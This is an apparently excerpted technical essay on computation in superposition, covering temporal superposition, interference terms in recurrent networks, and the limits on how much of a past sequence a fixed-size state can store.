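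Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the new network computes. Each input activates its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 inputs. The output layer identifies the input from the combination. To test this, they moved the activations that one input produced onto the neurons of another input. In every pair they tested, the strongest output then belonged to the second input. They also replaced the trained weights with a simplified version that keeps the combinations but has only three adjustable numbers. This raised the loss by 13 percent, whereas the loss of the obvious solution was about 28 times as high as the trained network's.

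This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. A drawback is that the network's outputs are systematically too small, because shrinking them also reduces the interference on the many inactive outputs. Language models minimize cross-entropy, which penalizes low probabilities for the correct token, rather than either of these losses, so we can't tell from these experiments how much language models compute in superposition.

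## Why does the number of features grow with sequence length in a recurrent network?

The networks discussed so far process each input independently. A recurrent network carries its hidden state from one step to the next, so inputs that arrived at different times have to share the same $m$ dimensions. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting overlap temporal superposition, and uses spatial superposition for the overlap that comes from having too many features in a single input.

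### One feature, many directions

Let $x_t$ be the list of the $d$ feature values in the input at step $t$. The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The $m \times d$ matrix $W_x$ gives each feature of the new input its direction, and the $m \times m$ recurrent weight matrix $W_h$ transforms whatever the state already contained. Since $h_{t-1}$ obeys the same equation, we can substitute it in, do the same for $h_{t-2}$, and so on:

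$$h_t = W_x x_t + W_h W_x x_{t-1} + W_h^2 W_x x_{t-2} + \dots = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W_s\, x_{t-s}, \qquad W_s = W_h^s W_x.$$

An input's age $s$ is the number of steps since it arrived. Column $i$ of $W_s$ is the vector for feature $i$ at age $s$. A feature such as "contains a dog" therefore has one vector when the dog is in the current input, another when it was in the previous input, and so on. The state encodes when the dog appeared by how many times $W_h$ has multiplied the original direction.

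These vectors can point in the same direction. If $W_h$ is the identity matrix, then $W_s = W_x$ at every age, the state is a running sum of the inputs, and the same inputs in a different order produce the same state. If $W_h$ multiplies everything by 0.8, a feature's vector shrinks with age but keeps its direction. A feature gets a new direction at each age only if $W_h$ turns its vector.

The idea of using one matrix to mark time appears earlier in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), which describes a recurrent network whose state holds the history of a sequence "in superposition". Each multiplication by the recurrent matrix moves the stored items to new addresses. The readout for an item of age $s$ needs no training because it can be computed as $W_x^\top W_h^{-s}$, which undoes $s$ steps of the recurrence and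 then compares the result with the original directions. Sharma and colleagues add an analysis of which directions training chooses, and why.

Independent evidence also suggests that trained networks separate inputs by age. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) found that networks that had learned the N-back task, which requires comparing the current object with the one shown $N$ steps earlier, kept objects from different steps apart in "chronological memory subspaces". This supports the idea that an input's age affects its representation, but it isn't evidence of superposition, because separate subspaces need not overlap.

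The unrolled sum is exact only when the recurrence is linear. Sharma and colleagues also study the update $h_t = W_x x_t + W_h\,\text{ReLU}(h_{t-1})$, for which the contributions of different inputs no longer simply add. But if the state contains only one nonzero input and its value is positive, the state is still that value times a fixed vector for each age, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The linear description therefore still holds when inputs are so rare that two are almost never in the state together.

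### Counting what the state must keep

The task determines how many of these vectors matter. In the delayed-recall task, which comes from Herbert Jaeger's work on recurrent networks in the early 2000s, the network has to output each input $\tau$ steps after it arrives. The target at step $t$ is $x_{t-\tau}$, or 0 during the first $\tau$ steps. When $\tau = 0$, the network has to reproduce the current input, and the task reduces to the feed-forward toy model.

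Just after $x_t$ arrives, the network needs $x_{t-\tau}$ for the current output and $x_{t-\tau+1}, \dots, x_t$ for later ones. That makes $\tau + 1$ inputs with $d$ features each, so the state must keep

$$d(\tau + 1)$$

feature-age pairs. Of these, $d$ are due now and the other $d\tau$ are waiting. With 10 features and a delay of 2, there are 30 pairs, which a state of width 10 can't represent along orthogonal directions. Sharma and colleagues also trained networks of width 100 on 75 features at the same delay. A feed-forward layer of that width could give every feature its own dimension, but the recurrent state has 225 pairs to hold.

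This is the number of features the network would have to keep to do the task perfectly. Shi and colleagues point out that a trained network may drop some of them instead, as in the feed-forward case.

### When longer sequences require more memory

After $t$ steps, the unrolled sum contains a term for each of the $t$ inputs. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025) concludes that every recurrent network must eventually either forget or use superposition, whereas a large enough feed-forward network can represent all its features separately.

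But the number of terms in the sum can grow without limit while the number of pairs that the network needs stays the same. In the delayed-recall task, inputs older than $\tau$ are useless, so forgetting them costs nothing. Sharma gives a construction, called a delay line, that does this perfectly. For one feature and a delay of 2, it uses three neurons. Each new value enters the first neuron, moves to the second and then to the third, where the network reads it out, and disappears at the next step. With $d$ such lines side by side, a state of width $d(\tau+1)$ makes no error on sequences of any length. A longer sequence therefore requires more memory only if the task depends on more of the past. For example, if the network must repeat an entire sequence of length $T$ after it ends, it has to keep $dT$ pairs, and any fixed width is eventually too small for orthogonal directions. (A transformer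 avoids this by letting its memory grow with the text.)

Two standard tests of recurrent networks, both of which Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, use, show that memory demand and sequence length can come apart:

- In the copy task, the network reads ten symbols, waits through a long run of blanks, and then repeats the symbols. It has ten symbols to remember whether the wait lasts 100 steps or 250.
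- In the adding problem, each step brings a number and a marker, and the network must output the sum of the two marked numbers. A running total is enough, whatever the length of the sequence.

Dobson and Ragni describe the limit on the state in terms of rank. They collect the derivatives of the state with respect to all the past inputs in one matrix, $[\partial h_t/\partial x_1 \;\cdots\; \partial h_t/\partial x_t]$. It has only $m$ rows, so its rank can't exceed $m$ however long the sequence gets, even if the recurrence is nonlinear. In the linear case, its blocks are the $W_s$. The rank limits how many of the directions can be linearly independent, but a nonlinear readout may still recover more than $m$ sparse features from them, as in a feed-forward layer.

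They then built a network like the delay line, with a width of eight times the sequence length. It solved the copy task at both waits and the adding problem at lengths of 100 and 250. A standard recurrent network of the same width diverged. Another, whose recurrent matrix had to be orthogonal, came close to solving the shorter copy task, but only temporarily, and it failed the other tests. So width alone was not enough. An orthogonal matrix can also shift inputs from one group of neurons to the next in a circle, so I think the orthogonal network was wide enough but training failed to find a recurrence that keeps inputs of different ages separate.

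### Two kinds of interference

Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways in which overlapping ages cause errors:

- Projection interference occurs when the readout picks up an input of the wrong age, because the vector for that age isn't orthogonal to the readout. One active input is enough.
- Composition interference occurs when several active inputs add up to a state that resembles the state for a different input. It needs at least two active inputs, but it doesn't depend on any particular readout.

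In the terms of the earlier sections, projection interference is cross-talk, and composition interference in its extreme form is a collision between two inputs.

For example, take a single input feature and a state with two dimensions. Each step rotates the state by 45° and shrinks it to 0.8 of its length. A new input of value 1 starts at $w_0 = (1, 0)$, and the vectors for the following ages are approximately

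$$w_1 = (0.57,\ 0.57), \quad w_2 = (0,\ 0.64), \quad w_3 = (-0.36,\ 0.36), \quad w_4 = (-0.41,\ 0).$$

As the input ages, its vector spirals in towards the origin. Suppose that the delay is 3. The readout $v$ should then respond to age 3, so we point it along $w_3$ and scale it so that $\langle v, w_3 \rangle = 1$. (This is the same readout that the 2017 formula gives.) Its response to age $s$ is

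$$a_s = \langle v, w_s \rangle = 0.8^{\,s-3} \cos\big(45^\circ (s-3)\big).$$

| Age $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response $a_s$ | −1.38 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 | −0.36 |

A perfect readout would have a 1 at age 3 and zeros everywhere else. Instead, an input of value 1 that has just arrived changes the output by −1.38, a larger change than the age-3 input causes. An input of age 2 contributes 0.88, and one of age 4 contributes 0.57. All three effects are projection interference.

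Two inputs of value 1 with ages 0 and 2 produce composition interference. Their sum is $(1, 0.64)$, which points about 33° above the horizontal axis. This is within about 12° of $w_1$, which points at 45°, so the two inputs together resemble a single input of age 1.

With slightly different values, the match is exact. An input of 0.57 at age 0 and one of 0.88 at age 2 add up to $(0.57, 0.57)$, the same state as a single input of 1 at age 1. If no further inputs arrive, the states stay identical. Two steps later, the correct output is 0 for the pair, whose ages are now 2 and 4, and 1 for the single input, whose age is now 3. No decoder can get both right from the same state, and our linear readout outputs 1 in both cases. Sharma describes this as shifting a feature in time, since the network treats inputs at the first and third steps as if they were a single input at the second.

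### The expected loss

To see what lowers the training loss, Sharma and colleagues calculate the expected squared error of a linear recurrent network on the delayed-recall task. They assume that each input is 0 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value $U$, independently of all the other inputs. With $\mu = \mathbb{E}[U]$ and $\nu = \mathbb{E}[U^2]$, we have $\mathbb{E}[x_t^2] = p\nu$, and the product of inputs from two different steps has expectation $p^2\mu^2$.

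For one input feature, the derivation takes three steps.

1. The output is $\sum_s a_s x_{t-s}$ and the target is $x_{t-\tau}$, so the error is
$$(a_\tau - 1)\,x_{t-\tau} + \sum_{s \neq \tau} a_s x_{t-s}.$$
2. Square the error and take the expectation. Each squared coefficient gets a factor of $p\nu$, and each product of coefficients from two different ages gets a factor of $p^2\mu^2$.
3. The products that involve $a_\tau - 1$ have the form $2(a_\tau - 1)a_s = 2a_\tau a_s - 2a_s$. Put $2a_\tau a_s$ with the other products and keep $-2a_s$ separate.

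For $t > \tau$, this gives

$$L_t = p\nu\,(a_\tau - 1)^2 + p\nu \sum_{s \neq \tau} a_s^2 - 2p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \neq \tau} a_s + p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \neq s'} a_s a_{s'}.$$

During the first $\tau$ steps the target is 0, so only the sums over $a_s^2$ and $a_s a_{s'}$ remain. Adding up the losses at each step gives the loss for the whole sequence. When Sharma and colleagues trained a two-neuron linear network with a delay of 3, the formula closely matched the measured loss throughout training.

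The four terms have the following meanings:

- Task error, $p\nu(a_\tau - 1)^2$, is zero when the readout returns the input that is due at its full value.
- Projection interference, $p\nu\sum a_s^2$, penalizes any response to an input of the wrong age, whether positive or negative.
- Mean correction, $-2p^2\mu^2\sum a_s$, exists because this network has no bias. If the inputs are positive on average, so is the target, and positive responses at the wrong ages can raise the average output towards it.
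- Composition interference, $p^2\mu^2\sum a_s a_{s'}$, is positive when the responses to different ages tend to add up and negative when they tend to cancel. It favors vectors on opposite sides of the state space.

In the derivation, $\nu$ is the second moment of the input values, $\mathbb{E}[U^2]$, although the paper's main text calls it the variance. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second moment is 1/3 and the variance is 1/12, so using the variance would make the first two terms four times too small.

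The table gives each term in the loss of the rotating state for inputs of this kind, when sequences are long. Each term is expressed as a multiple of $p\nu$, the expected loss of always outputting 0.

| Term | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection interference | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mean correction | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Composition interference | −3.2 | −0.3 | −0.03 |
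| Total | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

When every input is active, the negative response to the newest input cancels much of the positive response to the others. When inputs are sparse, this cancellation usually doesn't happen, and projection interference makes up almost the whole loss. In all three cases, the network does worse than one that always outputs 0. In the sparse case, shrinking the readout to 0.23 of its length lowers the total loss to about 0.77, which is still poor.

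The term called composition interference doesn't measure how often one history imitates another, though. Rearranging the loss, as Sharma and colleagues do in an appendix, makes this clearer:

$$L_t = \text{Var}[x]\left[(a_\tau - 1)^2 + \sum_{s \neq \tau} a_s^2\right] + p^2\mu^2\left(\sum_s a_s - 1\right)^2.$$

The last part is the squared difference between the average output and the average target. On long sequences, a trainable bias removes it, and then only the individual responses $a_s$ matter. It is also zero when the inputs have mean zero, even though the same pairs of inputs still collide. In the collision above, the wrong output of 1 is the sum of two responses of 0.5. Half of the squared error of 1 comes from the squares of these responses and half from their product. So the loss contains no separate penalty for imitation, and composition interference is better understood as a property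 of the state than as this term.

The formula also requires the inputs to be independent over time, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. In text, for instance, knowing one word makes the next much easier to predict. Correlated inputs add terms to the loss, and some of the interference might then be useful, as with correlated features in a feed-forward layer.

### Is this fundamentally different from the feed-forward case?

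Sharma and colleagues claim that temporal superposition is "fundamentally different" from the feed-forward kind, because the representation of a feature depends on when it occurred as well as on what it is. I think this is only partly right. We can stack the last $\tau + 1$ inputs into one long vector $f$ and put the matrices $W_0, \dots, W_\tau$ side by side to form $W$. Apart from the remains of older inputs, the state is then $h = Wf$, with $d(\tau+1)$ features. The overlap bound still applies. If the 30 vectors in the earlier example all had length 1, their squared overlaps would add up to at least $30 \cdot 20/10 = 60$. Age is one more property that distinguishes features, and the geometry doesn't depend on what the properties are. Recurrent networks differ from feed-forward ones in which arrangements of feature vectors they can produce and what they have to do with them.

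Unlike a feed-forward layer, the recurrent network generates all its directions with a single matrix. A feed-forward layer with 30 features and 10 neurons has 300 independently adjustable entries in $W$. The recurrent network has only the 200 entries of $W_h$ and $W_x$, even if the delay increases to 20 and the number of pairs to 210. Overlaps also carry forward in time. If a feature's vectors at ages 0 and 1 are parallel, multiplying both by $W_h$ gives parallel vectors at ages 1 and 2, and so on. The network therefore can't store waiting inputs along the same direction and separate them later. The collision in our example also repeats, since $w_{s+1} = 0.57\,w_s + 0.88\,w_{s+2}$ at every age $s$.

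The task also uses each input at only one age, whereas every feature in the feed-forward toy model has its own readout. Five features in a plane therefore produce 20 cross-talk terms, one for each pairing of a readout with another feature. Five ages of a single feature share one readout and produce only four. Sharma suggests for this reason that temporal superposition may be "cheaper" than spatial superposition, but leaves the hypothesis to future work. The advantage comes from the fixed delay, not from recurrence itself. The 2017 network has a separate readout for every age, and a task that could require any of them would bring back the other cross-talk terms.

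Storing an input until it is due also creates a problem that a feed-forward layer doesn't have, because the input must remain readable after later inputs arrive. In the rotating state, the three inputs that arrive after the one that is due account for 78 percent of the projection interference. They interfere so much because the older input has shrunk to about half the length of a new one.

The network could avoid this by not shrinking the state, but then it would never get rid of old inputs. Suppose it rotates the state by 72° per step without shrinking it. The vectors for ages 0 to 4 form a regular pentagon, which was a good arrangement for five sparse features in a feed-forward layer. But at age 5 the input returns to its starting point, where it is indistinguishable from a new one, and it returns there every five steps after that. The squared responses add up without limit, and the expected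 loss keeps growing with sequence length.

Sharma and colleagues argue that this holds for linear recurrences in general. Both parts of the rearranged loss are nonnegative, so the loss can stay finite as sequences get longer only if $a_s$ goes to zero as the input ages. Unless the weights happen to satisfy an exact condition, this requires the spectral radius $\rho$, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $W_h$, to be below 1. Their proof takes a limit of $W_h^s$ that doesn't exist for a pure rotation, but the conclusion holds there too, as the pentagon shows. In the rotating state, $\rho$ is 0.8.

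A linear network can keep an input at full strength until it is due and then erase it at once, as the delay line does, only if it has enough dimensions. Suppose a feature's vector is nonzero at age $\tau$ and zero at age $\tau + 1$. If the vectors $w_0, \dots, w_\tau$ were linearly dependent, some combination $\sum_s c_s w_s$ with weights that are not all zero would equal zero. Let $c_j$ be the first nonzero weight. Multiplying the combination by $W_h^{\tau - j}$ turns $w_j into w_\tau$ and all the later vectors into zero, which leaves $c_j w_\tau = 0$. This is impossible because $c_j$ and $w_\tau$ are both nonzero, so the $\tau + 1$ vectors are independent and the state must have at least $\tau + 1$ dimensions. A narrower linear network can only let old inputs fade gradually, and the same fading weakens the inputs it still needs. A ReLU inside the recurrence can remove this restriction,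 because it can set an old input's contribution to zero in a single step.

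## How much of a past sequence can a state of fixed size hold?

With no limits on precision or the readout, a single neuron can hold a sequence of any length. Suppose each input $x_t$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the neuron updates its state by $h_t = \tfrac12 h_{t-1} + \tfrac12 x_t$. In binary, $h_t$ is $0.x_t x_{t-1} x_{t-2}\dots$, so a readout that can inspect single digits recovers every input. If the neuron keeps only eight binary digits, only the last eight inputs can be recovered. A linear readout recovers less, even with perfect precision. Its best $R^2$ is 0.75 for the newest input, 0.19 for the one before and 0.05 for the one before that, and the scores for all inputs add up to exactly 1. Any limit on memory therefore depends on assumptions about the inputs, noise, readout and required accuracy.

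### Linear memory capacity

The oldest of these limits concerns linear readouts. Jaeger, who introduced the delayed-recall task, also proposed to measure a recurrent network's memory by how well linear readouts recover inputs of each age. For a single input feature with mean zero, the capacity at age $s$ is

$$\text{MC}_s = 1 - \frac{\min_v \mathbb{E}\left[(x_{t-s} - \langle v, h_t\rangle)^2\right]}{\text{Var}[x_t]},$$

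which is the $R^2$ of the best linear readout for that age. The memory capacity MC is the sum of $\text{MC}_s$ over all ages from 0 upwards. If the inputs are independent, it can't exceed the width $m$:

1. Replace the $m$ coordinates of the state by $m$ uncorrelated combinations of them, each with variance 1. A linear readout can absorb this change, so every $\text{MC}_s$ stays the same.
2. $\text{MC}_s$ is now the sum of the squared correlations between $x_{t-s}$ and the $m$ new coordinates.
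3. Because the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, the squared correlations of one coordinate with all past inputs add up to the share of its variance that a linear function of those inputs explains. This share is at most 1.
4. Adding up the shares of all $m$ coordinates gives $\text{MC} \leq m$.

The argument doesn't assume a linear recurrence. But in a linear network without noise, each coordinate is a weighted sum of past inputs, so every share is exactly 1 and $\text{MC} = m$. The only condition is that the state varies in all $m$ dimensions, and random weights satisfy it with probability 1, as Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, explain. Almost all linear networks of the same width therefore have the same memory capacity and differ only in how they divide it among ages. For two neurons, the division looks like this in a delay line and in the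 rotating state from the previous section, which turns by 45° and shrinks to 0.8 of its length at each step:

| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotating state | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With $d$ independent features per step, the $R^2$ values of all the feature-age pairs still sum to at most $m$. In the delayed-recall task, the average $R^2$ over the $d(\tau+1)$ pairs is therefore at most $m/(d(\tau+1))$. This is the temporal version of the limit $m/d$ for a feed-forward layer with a linear readout, and sparsity doesn't raise either limit.

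A nonlinear network can have a capacity far below $m$. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, studied networks with fixed random weights and an activation function that is linear near zero and saturates at $\pm 1$. The inputs were $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random. If $\sigma$ is small enough, the neurons stay in the linear range and the capacity is $m$. If $\sigma$ is large enough, the newest input alone determines whether each neuron is at $+1$ or $-1$, so older inputs are lost and the capacity is 1. The same weights can have the highest or the lowest possible capacity, depending only on the scale of the input. Ballarin and colleagues conclude that memory capacity has no practical value for comparing architectures. That seems right, but the upper bound is still useful because it holds at every input scale.

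### Noise favours orthogonal recurrence

Even if all linear networks have a capacity of $m$, the choice of recurrent matrix matters, partly because of noise. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer report that linear networks hold the most information when the recurrent matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. They report that this agrees with White, Lee and Sompolinsky's (2004) analysis of linear networks with noise.

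A two-neuron example shows the advantage of storing neighbouring ages in very different directions. In the first network, both neurons receive the input with weight 1 and multiply their previous values by 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. The vectors for ages 0, 1 and 2 are $(1, 1)$, $(0.5, 0.4)$ and $(0.25, 0.16)$, which lie within 13° of one another. To tell the ages apart, a readout has to amplify the small difference between the neurons. If each neuron also receives independent noise at every step, with 1 percent of the input's variance, the readout amplifies that noise too, and the memory capacity drops from 2 to about 1.43. A second network halves the state at each step and rotates it by 90°, which makes neighbouring ages orthogonal. With the same noise, its capacity is still about 1.94.

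Rounding errors in a computer have a similar effect on calculations of memory capacity. Ballarin and colleagues found that many published values for linear networks contradict the theorem because the vectors for successive ages become nearly parallel, which makes the calculation numerically unstable. Estimates from simulated data can also be too high, by roughly $m/(T-s)$ at age $s$ for suitably normalized states and a simulation of $T$ steps. For 100 neurons and 1,000 steps, the errors over the first 500 ages add almost 70 to the true capacity of 100. Several studies had recommended particular architectures on the basis of such errors.

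### Recalling one distant input

The delayed-recall task needs only one age at the output, so a network might try to spend its whole capacity there. With a linear recurrence it can't, because $\text{MC}_s$ never increases with age. One step later, the state is $W_h h_t$ plus a new, independent input. Anything that a linear readout can recover about an old input from this later state, another linear readout could have recovered at least as accurately from $h_t$. The capacity at age $\tau$ is therefore no larger than the average over ages 0 to $\tau$, and these sum to at most $m$. This gives

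$$\text{MC}_\tau \leq \frac{m}{\tau+1}.$$

*An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (François, Orvieto and Bach, 2025) proves the same bound in a different way and constructs a network that comes within a constant factor of it. At each step, all $m$ components of the network shrink by the factor $e^{-\alpha/\tau}$, and component $j$ rotates by the angle $\pi j/\tau$, where $j$ runs over whole numbers from $-(m-1)/2$ to $(m-1)/2$. After $\tau$ steps, component $j$ has made $j$ half-turns, so it points either in its original direction or in the opposite one. The readout flips the sign of every second component so that they all add up. At most other ages, the components point in different directions and largely cancel. They align again after another $2\tau$ steps, but with $\alpha = 1$ they have by then shrunk to about 14 percent of their size at age $\tau$. When $m$ is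 much smaller than $\tau$, this design reaches about half of the $R^2$ that the bound allows.

The components are also nearly aligned shortly before and after age $\tau$, so the network outputs a weighted average of the inputs around that age, over a window whose width is proportional to $\tau/m$. A small state can therefore retain information about the distant past, but only at low time resolution. François and colleagues call this trade-off an uncertainty principle.

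The blur matters less when the inputs are correlated. For $m = 100$ dimensions and a delay of $\tau = 1{,}000$, independent inputs limit the $R^2$ to about 0.1. If inputs $n$ steps apart have a correlation of $r^n$, an average over neighbouring inputs predicts the middle one better, and the bound on the $R^2$ becomes $3m/(\tau(1-r))$. This is 0.6 for $r = 0.5$, and for $r = 0.9$ it is above 1, so it no longer restricts the $R^2$. In experiments with a state of 128 dimensions, the advantage of starting training from evenly spaced rotations rather than random ones grew with the correlation. The design with $\alpha = 1/2$ is the same as S4D-Lin, a standard way to initialize state-space models, which are modern sequence models built on linear recurrences.

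### Sparse inputs and nonlinear decoders

A state of fixed size can hold a longer sequence if the inputs are sparse and the decoder uses that sparsity. Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2010) proposed treating the state as a set of compressed-sensing measurements of the input history. They conjectured that an orthogonal network could recover sequences with more steps than it has neurons if most inputs are zero. Their analysis assumed very large networks and approximated the dynamics by ignoring correlations between the states at different times. In *Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property*, Charles, Yap and Rozell (2013) replaced this analysis with a proof for the exact dynamics of finite networks.

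The usual compressed-sensing guarantees assume that the columns of the measurement matrix are independently random. In a recurrent network, the columns are $w_0, W_h w_0, W_h^2 w_0, \dots$, all generated by one matrix. Charles and colleagues let $W_h$ rotate the state in $m/2$ separate planes, with a random angle for each, and spread the input evenly over the planes. An input of age $s$ has then turned through $s$ times the angle of its plane, so each plane holds the strength of one frequency in the input history, in other words a Fourier coefficient. If an input of length $T$ is a combination of at most $k$ patterns from a known set, the network satisfies the restricted isometry property with high probability at a width of order

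$$m \sim k\, \mu^2 \log^4 T,$$

and the decoder that minimizes the sum of absolute values then recovers the whole input. The coherence $\mu$ measures how much the patterns resemble pure oscillations. It is 1, its best value, if the patterns are single time steps, so that at most $k$ inputs are nonzero. A pure oscillation is a bad case because it affects only the few planes whose frequencies lie close to its own.

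The fourth power of the logarithm may come from the proof technique, and Charles and colleagues mention a conjecture that the first power is enough. In one noiseless simulation, they fed a 480-step input made of 24 wavelets (short wave-like patterns) to a network of 100 neurons, and the decoder recovered all 480 values from the final state. Recovery also worked with slight noise over a wide range of widths and sparsity levels. Recovery was much worse for inputs made of cosines, as the theory predicts.

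The follow-up paper *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks* (Charles, Yin and Rozell, 2016) extends the result to several input streams at once. The necessary width is proportional to the number of nonzero values and depends only logarithmically on the total size of the input (its length times the number of streams). The width therefore depends mainly on how many of the $d(\tau+1)$ feature-age pairs are active, and only weakly on how many pairs there are in total.

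In most sequences, though, the number of active pairs grows with length. If each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$ at each step, about $k = p\,d\,(\tau+1)$ pairs are active, and the width must again grow in proportion to the delay. Sparsity reduces the width needed per step, but the growth is still linear. The feed-forward estimate of $m/(p \ln(1/p))$ features, which ignores a constant factor, also applies to pairs. At $p = 0.01$, a state of 1,000 dimensions could hold about 22,000 pairs, or 100 features for about 220 steps.

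An endless sequence adds a further difficulty, because a network that never shrinks its state accumulates all past inputs. Charles and colleagues therefore also studied networks that multiply the state by $q < 1$ at each step. If the decoder reconstructs too few past steps, the older inputs act as noise, but if it reconstructs too many, it has to recover inputs that have almost vanished. In simulations with 500 neurons, $q = 0.999$ and 400 nonzero inputs among 8,000, the error was lowest when the decoder reconstructed about the last 4,000 steps. However, the target was the faded history, in which an input from 4,000 steps back has less than 2 percent of its original size, so this doesn't mean that the network remembered all 4,000 steps equally well.

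### Random codes for sequences of tokens

Text is sparse in a particular way, since exactly one token out of a vocabulary of $d$ arrives at each step. Frady and colleagues analysed a network that stores such a sequence as a sum of random vectors:

1. Give each token a vector of $m$ random entries, each $+1$ or $-1$.
2. At each step, multiply the state by an orthogonal matrix, such as one that shuffles the coordinates, and add the new token's vector. After $T$ steps, the state is a sum of $T$ vectors.
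3. To read the token of age $s$, undo $s$ multiplications and take the dot product of the result with every token's vector.
4. Output the token with the highest score.

The correct token contributes $m$ to its own score. The cross-talk from the other stored tokens has random signs and partly cancels, as in a feed-forward layer with random directions. Its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{mT}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

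$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{mT}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{T}}.$$

Other distributions of the random entries give the same ratio, which explains why several older schemes of this type perform equally well. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each neuron at every step has the same effect as storing $T(1+\sigma^2)$ tokens instead of $T$.

A readout fails when one of the $d-1$ wrong tokens happens to score higher than the correct one. When failures are rare, their probability is approximately

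$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{d-1}{2}\, e^{-m/(4T)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \approx \frac{m}{4 \ln\frac{d-1}{2\varepsilon}}.$$

Because of the logarithm, near-perfect retrieval requires many fewer tokens than neurons. At 99 percent accuracy, 1,000 neurons can store about 35 characters from an alphabet of 27, or about 17 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The approximation slightly underestimates these numbers. When there are as many stored characters as neurons, the readout identifies only about 19 percent of the characters correctly, compared with the 4 percent expected from guessing.

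The state conveys the most information when it stores so many tokens that many are retrieved incorrectly. Frady and colleagues calculated how many bits the retrieved sequence reveals about the original. The maximum was about 0.4 bits per neuron for a vocabulary of 27 characters and slightly above 0.5 for large vocabularies. Storing more tokens makes each retrieved token less informative, but up to a point the total information still rises because there are more tokens to retrieve.

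They also tested whether training could improve on random vectors. With a fixed random orthogonal recurrence and 1,000 neurons, gradient descent on the token vectors and the readout reached the accuracy that the theory predicts for random codes but did not exceed it. They did not train the recurrent matrix, so the result doesn't rule out better codes with a different recurrence.

### Fading creates a recency effect

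In the orthogonal network, every stored token is equally easy to read, whatever its age. As the sequence continues, all of them become unreadable together. If each step also shrinks the state by a factor $\lambda < 1$, the cross-talk from old tokens stays bounded, and after a long sequence the ratio of signal to noise at age $s$ is

$$\lambda^s \sqrt{m(1-\lambda^2)}.$$

Recent tokens are now easier to read than old ones, which is called a recency effect. A smaller $\lambda$ makes tokens fade faster, which reduces the noise but also weakens the tokens that the network is supposed to remember. For a network with 10,000 neurons and an alphabet of 27 characters, 99 percent accuracy requires a ratio of about 5.4 by the formula above. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the network can read characters up to about 96 steps back. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the ratio is only 4.5 even for the newest character, so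 no character reaches the required accuracy. The best value is about 0.996, which extends the memory to about 128 steps.

Without fading, the same network could store a sequence of about 349 characters and then stop. The ratio of 349 to 128 is approximately Euler's number, $e \approx 2.72$. Maximizing the readable age over $\lambda$ gives this factor for any wide network, so the memory span is almost two thirds shorter when the network processes an endless stream. Frady and colleagues found that neurons with a saturating activation function forget in a similar way, because each neuron's limited range restricts how much old material can accumulate.

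### The limit from finite precision

Real computers store each coordinate with a fixed number of bits, which limits every possible network and decoder. A state with $m$ coordinates of $b$ bits each can take $2^{mb}$ different values. There are $d^T$ sequences of $T$ tokens, and a decoder can distinguish them all only if they lead to different states. This requires

$$T \leq \frac{mb}{\log_2 d}.$$

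A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so 1,000 tokens take about 15,600 bits. A state with 1,000 coordinates of 8 bits holds 8,000 bits, enough for 512 arbitrary tokens.

A state of fixed size can hold more tokens of natural text than of an arbitrary sequence. Natural text is partly predictable, and a network that predicts it well needs to store only what it can't predict. If each token carried 4 bits of new information on average, 8,000 bits would be enough for about 2,000 tokens. Random strings, names and numbers are hard to predict, so the network would have to store nearly all of their content.

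### Comparing the limits

For a state of 1,000 dimensions, the limits range from 17 tokens to any number of steps, because they concern different problems:

| Limit | Inputs | Noise and precision | Readout | Accuracy | Result for $m = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | Independent numbers | No noise, exact numbers | Linear | $R^2$, summed over ages | At most 1,000 |
| One delay $\tau$, linear recurrence | Independent numbers | No noise, exact numbers | Linear | $R^2$ at age $\tau$ | At most $1{,}000/(\tau+1)$ |
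| Sparse inputs | $k$ nonzero values in $T$ steps | Tolerates bounded noise | Sparse optimization | Exact without noise | $k$ of order $1{,}000/\log^4 T$, and $T$ may exceed 1,000 |
| Random token codes | Random tokens, $d = 50{,}000$ | Tolerates noise | Highest score wins | 99 percent per token | About 17 tokens |
| Finite precision | Arbitrary tokens, $d = 50{,}000$ | 8 bits per coordinate | Any | Exact | At most 512 tokens |

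The first and fourth rows count different things. Each of the 1,000 past inputs that linear readouts can recover is a single number, whereas each of the 17 tokens that the random code can store is a choice among 50,000 features. If the tokens were numbered, a delay line could recover the last 1,000 of them exactly, but each neuron would need 16 bits. With 8 bits per neuron, a token number takes two neurons, so the delay line holds 500 tokens, almost the maximum of 512.

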